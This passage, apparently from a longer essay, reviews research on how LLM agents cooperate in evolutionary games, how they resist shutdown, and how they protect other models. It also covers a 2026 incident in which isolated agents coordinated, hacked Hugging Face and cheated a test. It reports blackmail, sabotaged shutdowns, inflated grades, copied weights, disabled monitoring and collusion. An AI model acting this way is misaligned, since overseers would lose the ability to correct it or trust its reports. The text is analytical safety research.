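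He asked each model for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. They played matches of 1,000 rounds with the usual payoffs. He then simulated populations of 12 agents that each had one of the three attitudes. At every step, one agent made a copy of itself that replaced a randomly chosen agent, and high earners were more likely to be the ones copying. A run ended when all 12 agents had the same attitude. He did 500 runs for each condition. These are the shares in which the aggressive attitude took over, using the plainest of his three prompts:

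| | 4 of 12 aggressive at the start | 8 of 12 aggressive | 8 of 12 aggressive, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| If no attitude had an advantage | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 22% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 37% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 19% | 77% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 17% | 59% |
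| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 45% | 72% |

Without errors, aggression did badly because cooperative strategies soon retaliated, as in Axelrod's tournaments. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned just over 1 point a round against every kind of partner, while the cooperative strategies earned 3 with one another.

In the last column, each move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite. After one accidental defection, two players using tit for tat take turns punishing each other until another accident happens to stop them. These errors removed most of cooperation's advantage, and for the DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM strategies they turned it into a disadvantage.

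The four Chinese models differed more from one another than they did, on average, from the American ones. From an equal start, aggression took over in 5% of runs for both groups. Zúñiga Bolívar classes Qwen and Kimi as resistant to aggression and DeepSeek and GLM as vulnerable. The table supports this when agents make no mistakes, but when they do, Qwen has the highest figure of all.

His count of cooperative outcomes is less reliable. Cooperation was the most common result from an equal start in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt for the American models, but in only 6 of 12 for the Chinese ones. GPT-5.4 Mini had turned all the Chinese strategies into code, and when he had DeepSeek V4 redo about a tenth of them, the Chinese count rose from 6 to 9. Every change was between cooperative and neutral strategies, which nearly always cooperate with each other and earn almost the same, so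 which of them takes over is close to random.

The models wrote aggressive strategies because he asked for them, so his experiments show which strategies do well once they exist, but not which one a model would choose for itself. They also show that improving strategies can make aggression more successful. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its own strategies, the aggressive attitude took over in 59% of runs with an aggressive majority, up from 12%.

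### Why the size of the population matters

Retaliation works well between two players because it hurts only the cheat. In a group, a player who stops contributing to punish one cheat also hurts everyone else.

The standard example is a public-goods game. Four players each have 10 units, which they can put into a pot. The pot grows by a factor of 1.6, and all four share it equally, whether or not they contributed.

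| Number who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each withholder ends with | Average at the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | – | 16 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 13 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 11.5 |
| 0 | – | 10 | 10 |

At a table of four, a lone withholder gets 22 and the others get 12 each. The withholder does best, but the table's average falls from 16 to 14.5. If these four are the whole population and the others imitate the withholder, they all end up with 10. But an operator who compared several tables and kept the one with the best average would keep the one where everybody contributed. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment with language models by Celiktemel and others, in which prompts became selfish when the best individuals survived and stayed cooperative when the best groups did.

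In an experiment published in October 2026, Huynh and colleagues used a game in which withholding contributions can ruin the withholder as well as the other players. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, everyone loses everything with probability $p$. An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round. If $p$ is above one half, the group does better on average by meeting the target than by contributing nothing.

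Suppose $p$ is 0.9 and five players give 20 each, while the sixth gives 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. The pool reaches 118, which is 2 short of the target. The five each have 20 left and a 10% chance of keeping it, so they earn 2 on average. The sixth has 22 left and earns 2.2 on average. If it had given 2 in the last round, all six would have kept 20. Withholding those 2 units cut its average earnings from 20 to 2.2, but it still earns more on average than the other five.

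Something close to this happened with Qwen3-235B, which usually gave 2 in every round but the last. Huynh and colleagues had five models play with copies of themselves and with each other, then used the average payoffs to calculate which model would spread if agents imitated higher earners. In a population of six, all playing in one group, imitation favoured Qwen3-235B. At a $p$ of 0.9, groups would then reach the target 47% of the time, against 76% if the model were picked at random. In a population of 30 that mixed at random across many groups, imitation at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which gave its exact share almost every time.

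The reason is whom the agents compare themselves with. At a single table, the player with 2.2 units is slightly ahead of the players with 2. In a larger population, some agents sit at tables that reached the target, and they have 20 units, far more than 2.2. The change came at a population of only seven or eight, but it depended on fairly strong selection and on which models competed. At low risk, Qwen3-235B won in both populations.

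A larger population doesn't help if the groups that have to cooperate are large too. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the population at 512 and varied the group size. They asked three models for strategies that put either the group or the player first, using words such as "altruistic" or "selfish". The players were anonymous and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. After a few games of 20 rounds, each simulated user compared results with a random other user and was more likely to adopt that user's model and attitude if the other user had earned more. Each run lasted 2,000 generations.

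Besides a public-goods game and a collective-risk game, they used a common-pool game, in which players harvest something that grows back, such as a forest. The table gives the final share of users with a group-minded strategy and their welfare, on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%):

| | Group-minded, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Group-minded, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
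|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups did better because some consisted entirely of cooperators by chance, and those groups earned enough that others imitated them. If half the population cooperates, one in 16 random groups of four will be all cooperators, but practically no group of 64 will. This can't fully explain the public goods results, because a contributor in the four-player example gets back only 4 of every 10 put in. When groups are random, an unconditional contributor therefore always earns less on average than a withholder. The strategies probably also needed to respond to one another, and a group of four can react to a single withholder far more easily than a group of 64.

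The payoff rule also helps explain the public-goods result. The pot doubled whatever the size of the group, so a player who put in 1 unit got back half a unit in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. Players in the larger groups therefore had a much stronger temptation to contribute nothing, as well as more people to cooperate with.

Group-minded strategies did not always produce good results for the group either. In the common-pool game, groups of 64 made up entirely of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's group-minded strategies achieved only half the possible welfare. In the collective-risk game, where half the players had to contribute, group-minded strategies often contributed more than was needed. Both results fit Hanson's doubt that minds with the same values would automatically coordinate well.

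### Contracts, mediators and reputations

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways players can change the game they are in. They tested six models on four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public-goods game, and told each model to maximise its own points.

When they played only once, the newer models nearly always defected, even when both players ran on the same model. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Ordinary game theory recommends defecting here. The newer models' defection counts against Hofstadter's argument for mirrored choice only if the players knew they were facing a copy.

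A contract can make cooperation the better choice even in a single round. With the usual payoffs, suppose both players agree that anyone who defects pays the other 3 points. A then gets 3 by cooperating, even if B defects, because B has to pay. By defecting, A gets 2 if B cooperates and 1 if B defects. A mediator chooses for any player who lets it. It could announce that it will cooperate if both players let it choose, and defect if only one does. In the experiment, the models proposed contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use.

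Tewolde and colleagues also tested repeated play with one partner, and two kinds of reputation with changing partners. They first measured results with all six models equally common. Then they calculated what would happen if successful models became more common. In the usual form of this calculation, a model with share $x_i$ and payoff $f_i$ has a share in the next step of

$$x_i' = x_i\,\frac{f_i}{\bar f}$$

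where $\bar f$ is the average payoff. If two models each have half the population and earn 3 and 2, their shares become 60% and 40%. After 1,000 such steps, the results were as follows, with 0% for the payoff when everyone defects and 100% when everyone cooperates:

| | All models equally common | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Single round, nothing added | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, partner's record and its earlier partners' records | 23% | not calculated |
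| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not calculated |
| Repeated play with one partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The same pressure to earn more removed the little cooperation there was in the plain games and made cooperation almost universal in games whose rules rewarded it. The models that handled the rules badly, especially GPT-4o, lost most of their share.

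Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons the models gave for their moves, and most concerned the player's own payoff. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but cooperation that occurs only when it benefits the player doesn't require concern for the partner. This is good evidence against the pessimists' claim that minds without empathy would not cooperate.

Reputation was the weakest mechanism, and it is also the one that copying threatens most. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. If agents treat newcomers that well, a cheat has an incentive to return as a new copy. Giving the models more information about a partner's past made the results slightly worse, perhaps because they handle long histories poorly.

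A longer future did not have the effect theory might suggest either. The researchers varied the chance of another round of the prisoner's dilemma between 0.7 and 0.9. With a fixed partner this made little difference, which is reasonable, since the payoffs (3, 2, 1 and 0) give the same threshold of one half and all the chances tested were above it. With reputations, the models cooperated more when the future was shorter, and nobody has a good explanation for this.

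The contracts did well partly because the experiment collected every payment automatically. A real contract with an AI needs somebody who can find the agent that broke it and take something from it. A copy that no longer exists can't pay 3 points, so the contract would have to bind the operator, or the agent would have to leave a deposit in advance.

The effect of punishment also depends on how it is set up. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) describes a preliminary simulation in which agents chose between cheap and expensive meals on a shared bill. When the punishments had no explicit values, defecting agents had taken over by the second iteration.

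### What "selection" means in these studies

In Vallinder and Hughes's game, new agents replaced some of the old ones. The new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, rather than copying them with small random changes. If a model tends to write friendlier strategies than the ones it reads, the society would become more cooperative over ten generations even if the survivors were chosen at random.

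Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the donor game can't rule this out. In their market experiment, they compared each market with the populations that lost agents at random. Final accuracy in both markets differed significantly from accuracy in those populations, so they could attribute the changes in accuracy to selection. They could not attribute the rise in tokens in the market that fined errors to selection, because its final 443 tokens per answer was not significantly above the random populations' 383. In eight of ten runs of the market that charged for tokens, every surviving agent descended from a single founder, which never happened in the random populations. An equally simple control for the donor game would be to keep six random agents in each generation instead of the six richest.

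The other studies used forms of "selection" less like the biological kind. Zúñiga Bolívar, and Willis and colleagues, had simulated agents copy an attitude, then drew each agent's strategy from a collection the models had written beforehand. Huynh and colleagues and Tewolde and colleagues calculated how shares would change from payoffs they had already measured. No model's weights changed, and no model received information about whether its share was growing or shrinking. These methods are sensible for studying customers who switch to a better product, but they can't show whether training a model in such an environment would change how it treats its partners, which could happen if developers rewarded it for its earnings.

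### Famous games and fixed habits

Language models are trained on many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, including accounts of tit for tat. Tewolde and colleagues found that the models they tested did best in that game, and suspect that its frequent appearance in training data is one reason. A model that writes a retaliating strategy may be reproducing a well-known answer from that data.

Zúñiga Bolívar's results give some support to this. When one of his prompts disguised the game as a practical situation, such as a trade negotiation, aggression took over from an equal start more often for all eight models than when the prompt used the language of game theory. The rate rose from 2% to 24% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 1% to 14% for Qwen3-Max, but only from 2% to 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The disguise changed more than the game's name, so familiarity with the game may not be the only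 cause. Still, most dilemmas that deployed agents face will be unlabelled.

Researchers disagree about how much the wording of a prompt matters. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that replacing words with synonyms can change models' behaviour. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), by contrast, models facing a social dilemma fell into two types, one more egoistic and one more altruistic, and the split persisted under every prompt change the researchers tried.

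Huynh and colleagues found that four of their five models gave about 20 units in self-play at every positive level of risk, and rewording the prompt made little difference to those averages for most models. Human groups in the original version of this game reached the target in half their games when the risk was 90%, and never when it was 10%. Four of the five models also contributed when the risk was zero. Contributing then protects nobody and only costs the player money, so it looks more like a habit of paying one's share than generosity or caution.

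When asked separately whether contributing or withholding would earn more, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions stayed nearly the same. Grok 4.20, which often gave almost everything it had, kept contributing to pools that had already reached the target. With partners who always gave the maximum, it wasted about 16 units a game this way.

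A shared habit can also make copies fail together. When six copies of Qwen3-235B played each other, almost all of them gave nothing in the last round, and their groups nearly always missed the target. Every group would have reached it if each copy had repeated its previous move. Adding a player with a different habit sometimes helped. Most groups of five Qwen3-235B copies and one Grok 4.20 player succeeded, because the Grok player contributed far more than its share. But groups made up only of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite copies had never failed, and groups of five such copies and one Qwen3-235B player succeeded in only 11 of 30 games.

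Huynh and colleagues did change the habit with one sentence, which told the models that they were in a paid experiment and that nothing mattered to them except their own final payoff. At zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution fell from 18 units to 0.3, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 19.9 to 1.4. At a risk of 10%, both still gave about 20, although withholding would have earned them more on average. Only GPT-5.6 Luna then adjusted its contributions roughly in line with the payoffs, giving 7.7 units at low risk and 20.1 at high risk. An operator who tells an agent to care only about its own earnings may therefore get selfish behaviour in some situations and generous behaviour in others, depending on which ones still trigger the habit.

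## Language models faced with scarcity or shutdown

The agents in those games played for points or money. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (August 2025), Masumori and Ikegami simulated language model agents that lived on energy and died if they ran out. The researchers wanted to see what the agents would do if nobody told them to survive.

The experiment adapted Sugarscape, a 1996 computer model in which simple creatures wander over a grid and gather sugar. The adapted version used a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Moving to the next square used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and reproducing used 150. An agent that stepped onto an energy source gained 50. It could see two squares in every direction, and it could give energy to any agent in view or kill that agent and take its energy. The language model wrote down its reasoning before each move and could read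 its notes from the last three steps.

Masumori and Ikegami set the agents no goal, but their instructions weren't neutral. They told each agent that it would die if its energy dropped below zero and that it could "attack and kill" others. At every step, the program also listed the agent's parent, its descendants, how many steps it had survived and who had attacked it, then prompted it for its thoughts and feelings. A person reading this would probably infer that the point was to stay alive and have descendants, and a model trained on human text may well infer the same. The researchers saw similar behaviour when they used milder words for killing, but that test changed only one phrase.

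### When food was plentiful

To study reproduction, Masumori and Ikegami switched off sharing and attacking and supplied plenty of energy. The population grew exponentially for 200 steps, with few deaths. Most agents reproduced soon after they had the necessary 150 units of energy, while some saved much more first. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the agents had an intrinsic drive to reproduce. They ran this test only on GPT-4o-mini because a growing population became too expensive to run.

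Almost any agents that sometimes reproduce and rarely die will multiply like this. Reproducing was one of six moves on the list, so an agent choosing at random would pick it a sixth of the time. Masumori and Ikegami compared the agents' movements with a random walk, but they made no such comparison for reproduction. They also found that the agents' energy when they reproduced varied in a way that resembles Taylor's law, a pattern ecologists see in animal populations. But the same law fits a lot of data unrelated to living things, so the resemblance is little evidence of an instinct.

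The next experiment allowed sharing and attacking again and limited the population to 60. Over 1,000 steps, GPT-4o agents shared often and occasionally attacked. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents attacked more when they shared less. GPT-4.1-mini agents kept trying to reproduce and shared very little, but never attacked. Once these agents had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, they mostly stayed where they were, whereas GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

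### When killing meant living longer

Masumori and Ikegami then put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources anywhere. An agent that stood still would last about 20 steps, and one that killed the other at once would last about 40. They repeated the test with one extra sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

In a separate test, they told an agent to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps, and warned it that the way led through poison that would soon kill it. The last column gives how often each model went ahead anyway:

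| | Attacked | Shared | Attacked when told it was a game | Obeyed despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

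The percentages and their spreads are consistent with six trials per condition, so 83% would mean five out of six. A model that attacked 30% of the time would get through six trials without an attack about 12% of the time, so the zeros are weak evidence that a model never attacks. GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one, but if the extra sentence had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

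GPT-4o attacked less when told it was playing a game, and Masumori and Ikegami read that as a sign that its attacks otherwise reflected a real survival instinct. But one could equally argue that an instinct shouldn't depend on a single sentence. Models sometimes apologised as they attacked. One wrote, "I am forced to attack due to my low energy. No hard feelings," which sounds much like a character in a story about castaways.

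Both agents in each trial apparently ran on the same model, so GPT-4o was killing a copy of itself, though nobody told it that. In many other trials, the two agents searched for food together until both starved. Searching was reasonable, because the standard instructions said the grid contained energy sources.

The poison test is also hard to interpret. On a safe route, every model except GPT-4o-mini always obeyed, so the poison clearly deterred some of them. But the warning didn't say whether an agent would live long enough to reach the treasure, so a model that turned back could have been trying to avoid failing the task as much as trying to survive. The models that always went ahead got only about 7 squares north on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route, which suggests that the poison killed them on the way.

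The models' behavior seems to have depended more on the situation than on any general survival instinct, which should have appeared in both tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed the other agent in half its trials, yet it always walked into the poison when told to. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its energy away in five trials out of six but usually avoided the poison. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and both always obeyed the order to cross the poison.

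### When people announce a shutdown

Other researchers have told models that people were about to switch them off or replace them. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews the best-known tests. In a 2025 test, Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it wasn't instructed to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied. Palisade later strengthened the instruction, which reduced resistance in most models, but Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time. Models also resisted more when told that nobody would ever run them again.

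Researchers at Google DeepMind thought the instructions might be the problem, since a model couldn't both finish the maths and accept shutdown. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each of several versions of the test, and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. With no advance warning, it complied in 7% of runs. A warning that it should allow a shutdown raised this to 84%. When the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths, it complied every time, even when it was also told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting.

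The DeepMind researchers then reused the unclear instructions but announced the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. An agent that valued its own survival should resist a shutdown after the work as much as one during it. Gemini's written reasoning often raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle, which suggests another source of confusion. The researchers did not test Grok 4, though, so its resistance may have a different cause.

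One of Palisade's researchers has agreed that the resistance comes largely from something like a drive to finish the task. People disagree about how reassuring this is. Omohundro's chess robot would also resist shutdown without any wish to live, and critics of the DeepMind reading say that a model that concludes anew in each session that staying on is useful would be just as dangerous as one with a permanent wish to survive. Defenders of the reading answer that an operator can override a goal that came from the prompt by adding a sentence to the prompt. That would be much less effective against a goal the model had acquired in training and carried between tasks.

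The models' behavior in Anthropic's tests is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task. In June 2025, its researchers gave 16 models from several companies access to the emails of an invented company. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Several models tried to blackmail him by threatening to expose the affair. Most of the models still sometimes tried blackmail after the researchers removed their assigned goal and told them that their replacement would have the same priorities.

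If a model cared only about what its successor would achieve, it should have let itself be replaced, just as one of two copies with the same goal should give way to the other. Some models wrote that they couldn't verify the claim about the successor, a doubt Omohundro expects even between copies. Others wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic's researchers suspected a mixture of causes, including faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up. They had deliberately removed less harmful options, and they had not seen models behave this way in real use.

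The wording of a goal can strongly affect whether a model misbehaves. In Apollo Research's 2024 tests of OpenAI's o1, which Chin also reviews, the model tried to switch off its monitoring in about 5% of runs when the instructions stressed its goal, and in under 1% when they did not. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports a broader Google DeepMind result, published in March 2026. The researchers concluded that earlier findings of blackmail and sabotage came largely from prompts that stressed how important the goal was. Without such language, which companies hardly ever use in their own prompts, the risk fell to almost nothing. *SchemeArena* (2026) describes similar tests on five agents, in which adding a long-term goal increased covert misbehaviour more than any other change, though some misbehaviour remained without one.

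### When the shutdown threatens another model

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter and colleagues tested whether a model would protect another model from shutdown without being asked to. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts also did not stress the importance of finishing the task, so the explanation in DeepMind's March results doesn't easily apply.

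The model under test worked for an invented company called OpenBrain. In some tasks, it graded another model's work, which deserved to fail, and a failing grade meant the company would shut that model down. In others, it managed files on a server that held the other model's weights, and following its instructions meant the weights would be lost. The researchers looked for four kinds of disobedience: inflating the grade, disabling the shutdown, moving the weights to safety, and behaving well only when the model believed people were watching. A model may also misgrade work by mistake, so the researchers subtracted a baseline for the grading tasks.

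They also varied the history between the two models. A company file or a summary in the model's memory described their past work together and gave a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good partner, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for a bad one. The other model never sent a message or asked for help during the task. It appeared only as a record of past work, answers to grade or a file to move.

All eight models protected the other model in at least some tasks. They did so more for good partners, but protected even bad ones to some extent. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted partner in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro moved a partner's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly, refusing the task, calling the shutdown unethical, and sometimes arguing that the other model deserved an appeal. The researchers also ran the weight-moving tasks in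 two programs that companies use for real agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved the weights there too.

Models also protected themselves more when the materials mentioned a partner. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, found the same effect in a separate experiment on four models. The rates show how often a model resisted its own shutdown:

| | No partner mentioned | Partner mentioned |
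|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, in Potter and colleagues' tests | 1% | 31% |
| GPT-4o, in Yang's tests | 1% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, in Yang's tests | 2% | 83% |

A drive to survive does not easily explain this result, because a model that valued its own existence should resist shutdown whether or not it has a partner. In Potter and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash gave a social reason, writing that its partner would lose a partner if it were shut down. The record of their work together may have made the task resemble a story about colleagues, or it may have drawn attention to the shutdown. One could check by giving the model an equally long record that mentions the shutdown but no partner. Not every model reacted in the same way, since Yang describes one type of response as full compliance.

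Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown only 1% of the time when no partner was mentioned, yet it often disobeyed to save another model. We can't compare the two rates exactly, because disabling a shutdown and moving a file are different acts. Still, the result is awkward for the pessimists, since we would hardly expect it from a mind that cared only about its own survival.

### Whether the models side with other AIs

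Fortune (2026) quoted the researchers' statement that the models "went to extraordinary lengths to preserve" another AI. This could reflect solidarity among AIs against people, or a general reluctance to see anyone removed. The original experiment couldn't distinguish the two because the one at risk was always an AI.

Independent researchers then repeated the experiment with five of the original models, using at least 50 runs for each model, task and kind of history. In most tasks, models again gave more protection to partners with a better record. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones. Those for Gemini 3 Flash, the model behind the 99.7% figure, differed by more than 20 points in some cases. When Potter and colleagues reran Gemini 3 Flash with their original set-up, their results also differed from those they had published, so Google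 may have changed the model in the meantime.

The independent researchers also replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and kept everything else the same. Across the four models they tested this way, they found no significant difference between protecting the AI and protecting the human. So there is little reason to think the models were loyal to AIs as a group.

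The test could easily have missed a modest preference. If a model protects about half of its partners, a gap of up to about 20 percentage points could be chance with 50 runs on each side. The human also had less to lose, since a fired person can look for another job but a deleted model may be gone for good. Equal rates of protection therefore need not mean equal concern. A sharper test would make a model choose between an AI and a person, and Potter and colleagues have begun working on such dilemmas.

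Even if the models weren't acting out of solidarity, the behaviour is a problem for people who use one AI to check another, because a model that inflates everyone's grades, human or AI, is still a bad supervisor. The models also failed to cooperate with the people who had given them the job, whom they deceived or disobeyed to help the partner in the files.

### Telling the explanations apart

Unclear instructions explain a good deal of Palisade's results, because clearer ones removed the resistance in three models. They explain much less about why models protected other models, since a request to grade someone's answers accurately isn't ambiguous. The independent researchers also had GPT-4.1-mini classify Kimi K2.5's written reasoning in runs where it had moved weights against instructions. In 99% of these runs, the reasoning acknowledged the conflict and gave a reason for going ahead. Written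 reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to why a model acts, but Kimi evidently hadn't misunderstood its instructions.

Instrumental reasoning fits the experiments in which resistance disappeared once the work was done. It could also give a model a reason to keep a good partner that might be useful later, but not one that has always been a nuisance. Cleverer models would presumably do more of this reasoning. But in the Qwen3.5 family, the independent researchers found that smaller models protected their partners more, although protection didn't fall steadily with size. More time to reason increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2.

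A simpler possibility is that developers train models to avoid causing harm, and the models apply this too widely. This would explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly and why human employees got similar protection. Kahn points out that Anthropic's written principles for Claude forbid helping anyone to harm others, and also state that Anthropic will try to preserve the weights of retired models. The explanation also fits the effect of a good history, since most people think it worse to dismiss a good colleague than a bad one. One could test it by telling the model that the company keeps a backup of its partner. If the model is only avoiding harm, it should then follow the instructions, because somebody could run the partner again.

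Models may also imitate stories, as we would expect if they learn social dispositions from human writing. Human fiction contains many loyal friends and some computers that refuse to be switched off. OpenBrain is even the name of the AI company in *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which an AI deceives its makers. Anthropic's later training results give this explanation some support. Chin reports that Anthropic reduced Claude's blackmail rate in its tests from 65% to 19% by training it on examples of safety principles and on fiction about well-behaved AIs. We can't tell how much the fiction contributed because the training combined the two.

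To find out when in training the behaviour appears, the independent researchers tested OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. The rates for the four kinds of disobedience added up to 16.3 after the first stage of fine-tuning, 17.5 after the second and 15.1 in the finished model. The total hardly changed, but the model became less likely to move weights and more likely to behave well only when observed. So the later stages neither created nor removed the behaviour in this model. The researchers couldn't test the version before fine-tuning because it couldn't use the necessary tools, so the behaviour could still come from either the original training text or the first stage of fine-tuning.

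The behavior probably has different causes in different experiments. A drive to finish the task seems to best explain most of the resistance to shutdown in Palisade's experiments, while overextended harm avoidance and habits learned from human writing fit the protection of partners better. Potter and colleagues also leave open that models might have a real preference for preserving each other. None of the results can be explained only by a model wanting survival for its own sake, although Anthropic's scenario without a goal comes closest to requiring that explanation.

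Most of these results come from models that newer ones have since replaced. According to Chin, recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original blackmail test. He warns that the underlying motive may show up in other ways, and lists four other kinds of misbehaviour that Anthropic found in later tests. But one of the four is helping a user commit fraud, which has no obvious connection to self-preservation. The independent researchers found that Kimi K3, a newer model, still moved its partner's weights, usually while noting that this went against its instructions.

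A model may also score low on a well-known test because it recognizes the test. In Anthropic's experiments, Claude attempted blackmail much more often when it reasoned as if the situation were real. In the shutdown test, Gemini sometimes disobeyed because it thought it was solving a puzzle. A model that suspects it is being tested can therefore look safer or more dangerous than it would be in real use.

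## The July 2026 incident in which isolated AI agents organised themselves

In July 2026, some AI agents that OpenAI was running on an automated test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They wanted to cheat, and broke in mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on the test separately and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages and soon began dividing up the work.

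OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents used one shared message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

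Around 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest ran on the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were therefore copies of one another, though they often had different tasks. Researchers had given copies games to play before, but nobody had planned for these copies to meet.

The 1,200 agents are not a fair sample of all those OpenAI started. The investigators studied only agents that had used the board, so we can't tell how many others noticed it and carried on with their own work. An agent that could solve its task honestly also had much less reason to look for help.

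### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although it was one of the two models in the attack. Sol made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Its summaries may therefore make the agents look kinder or better organised than they were. The investigators never caught it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but doubts this will stay true.

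OpenAI also limited the investigation by choosing the dates, keeping the power to remove non-public information from the report, and allowing only thirty exact quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, the cuts removed nothing important to their conclusions. A bigger problem is that the seven questions they had agreed on with OpenAI did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, and OpenAI had blocked access to the main model, even for its own researchers. Nobody could run the agents again with one condition changed, so the only evidence about their motives is what they did and wrote during one week.

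### How the agents organised themselves

The board began when one agent decided that its task was impossible and posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had sent 1,188 messages. The next morning a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. The first agent sent its notes so that the newcomer could take over the research, much as one of two copies with the same goal might give way to the one with the faster machine.

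The successor became the board's main coordinator. It handed out hundreds of jobs, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that took them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it. Other agents formed teams with agents that had the same task, which they called their "exact duplicates".

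The agents also made rules for sharing, under which an agent could own a file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one team, a shared file vanished while its owner wasn't responding. A teammate had a backup but hesitated because the team had agreed that only the owner would make changes. It looked up what another agent had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. In another case, an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and then went ahead.

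Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically. A signature proved that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent was honest. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures and had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

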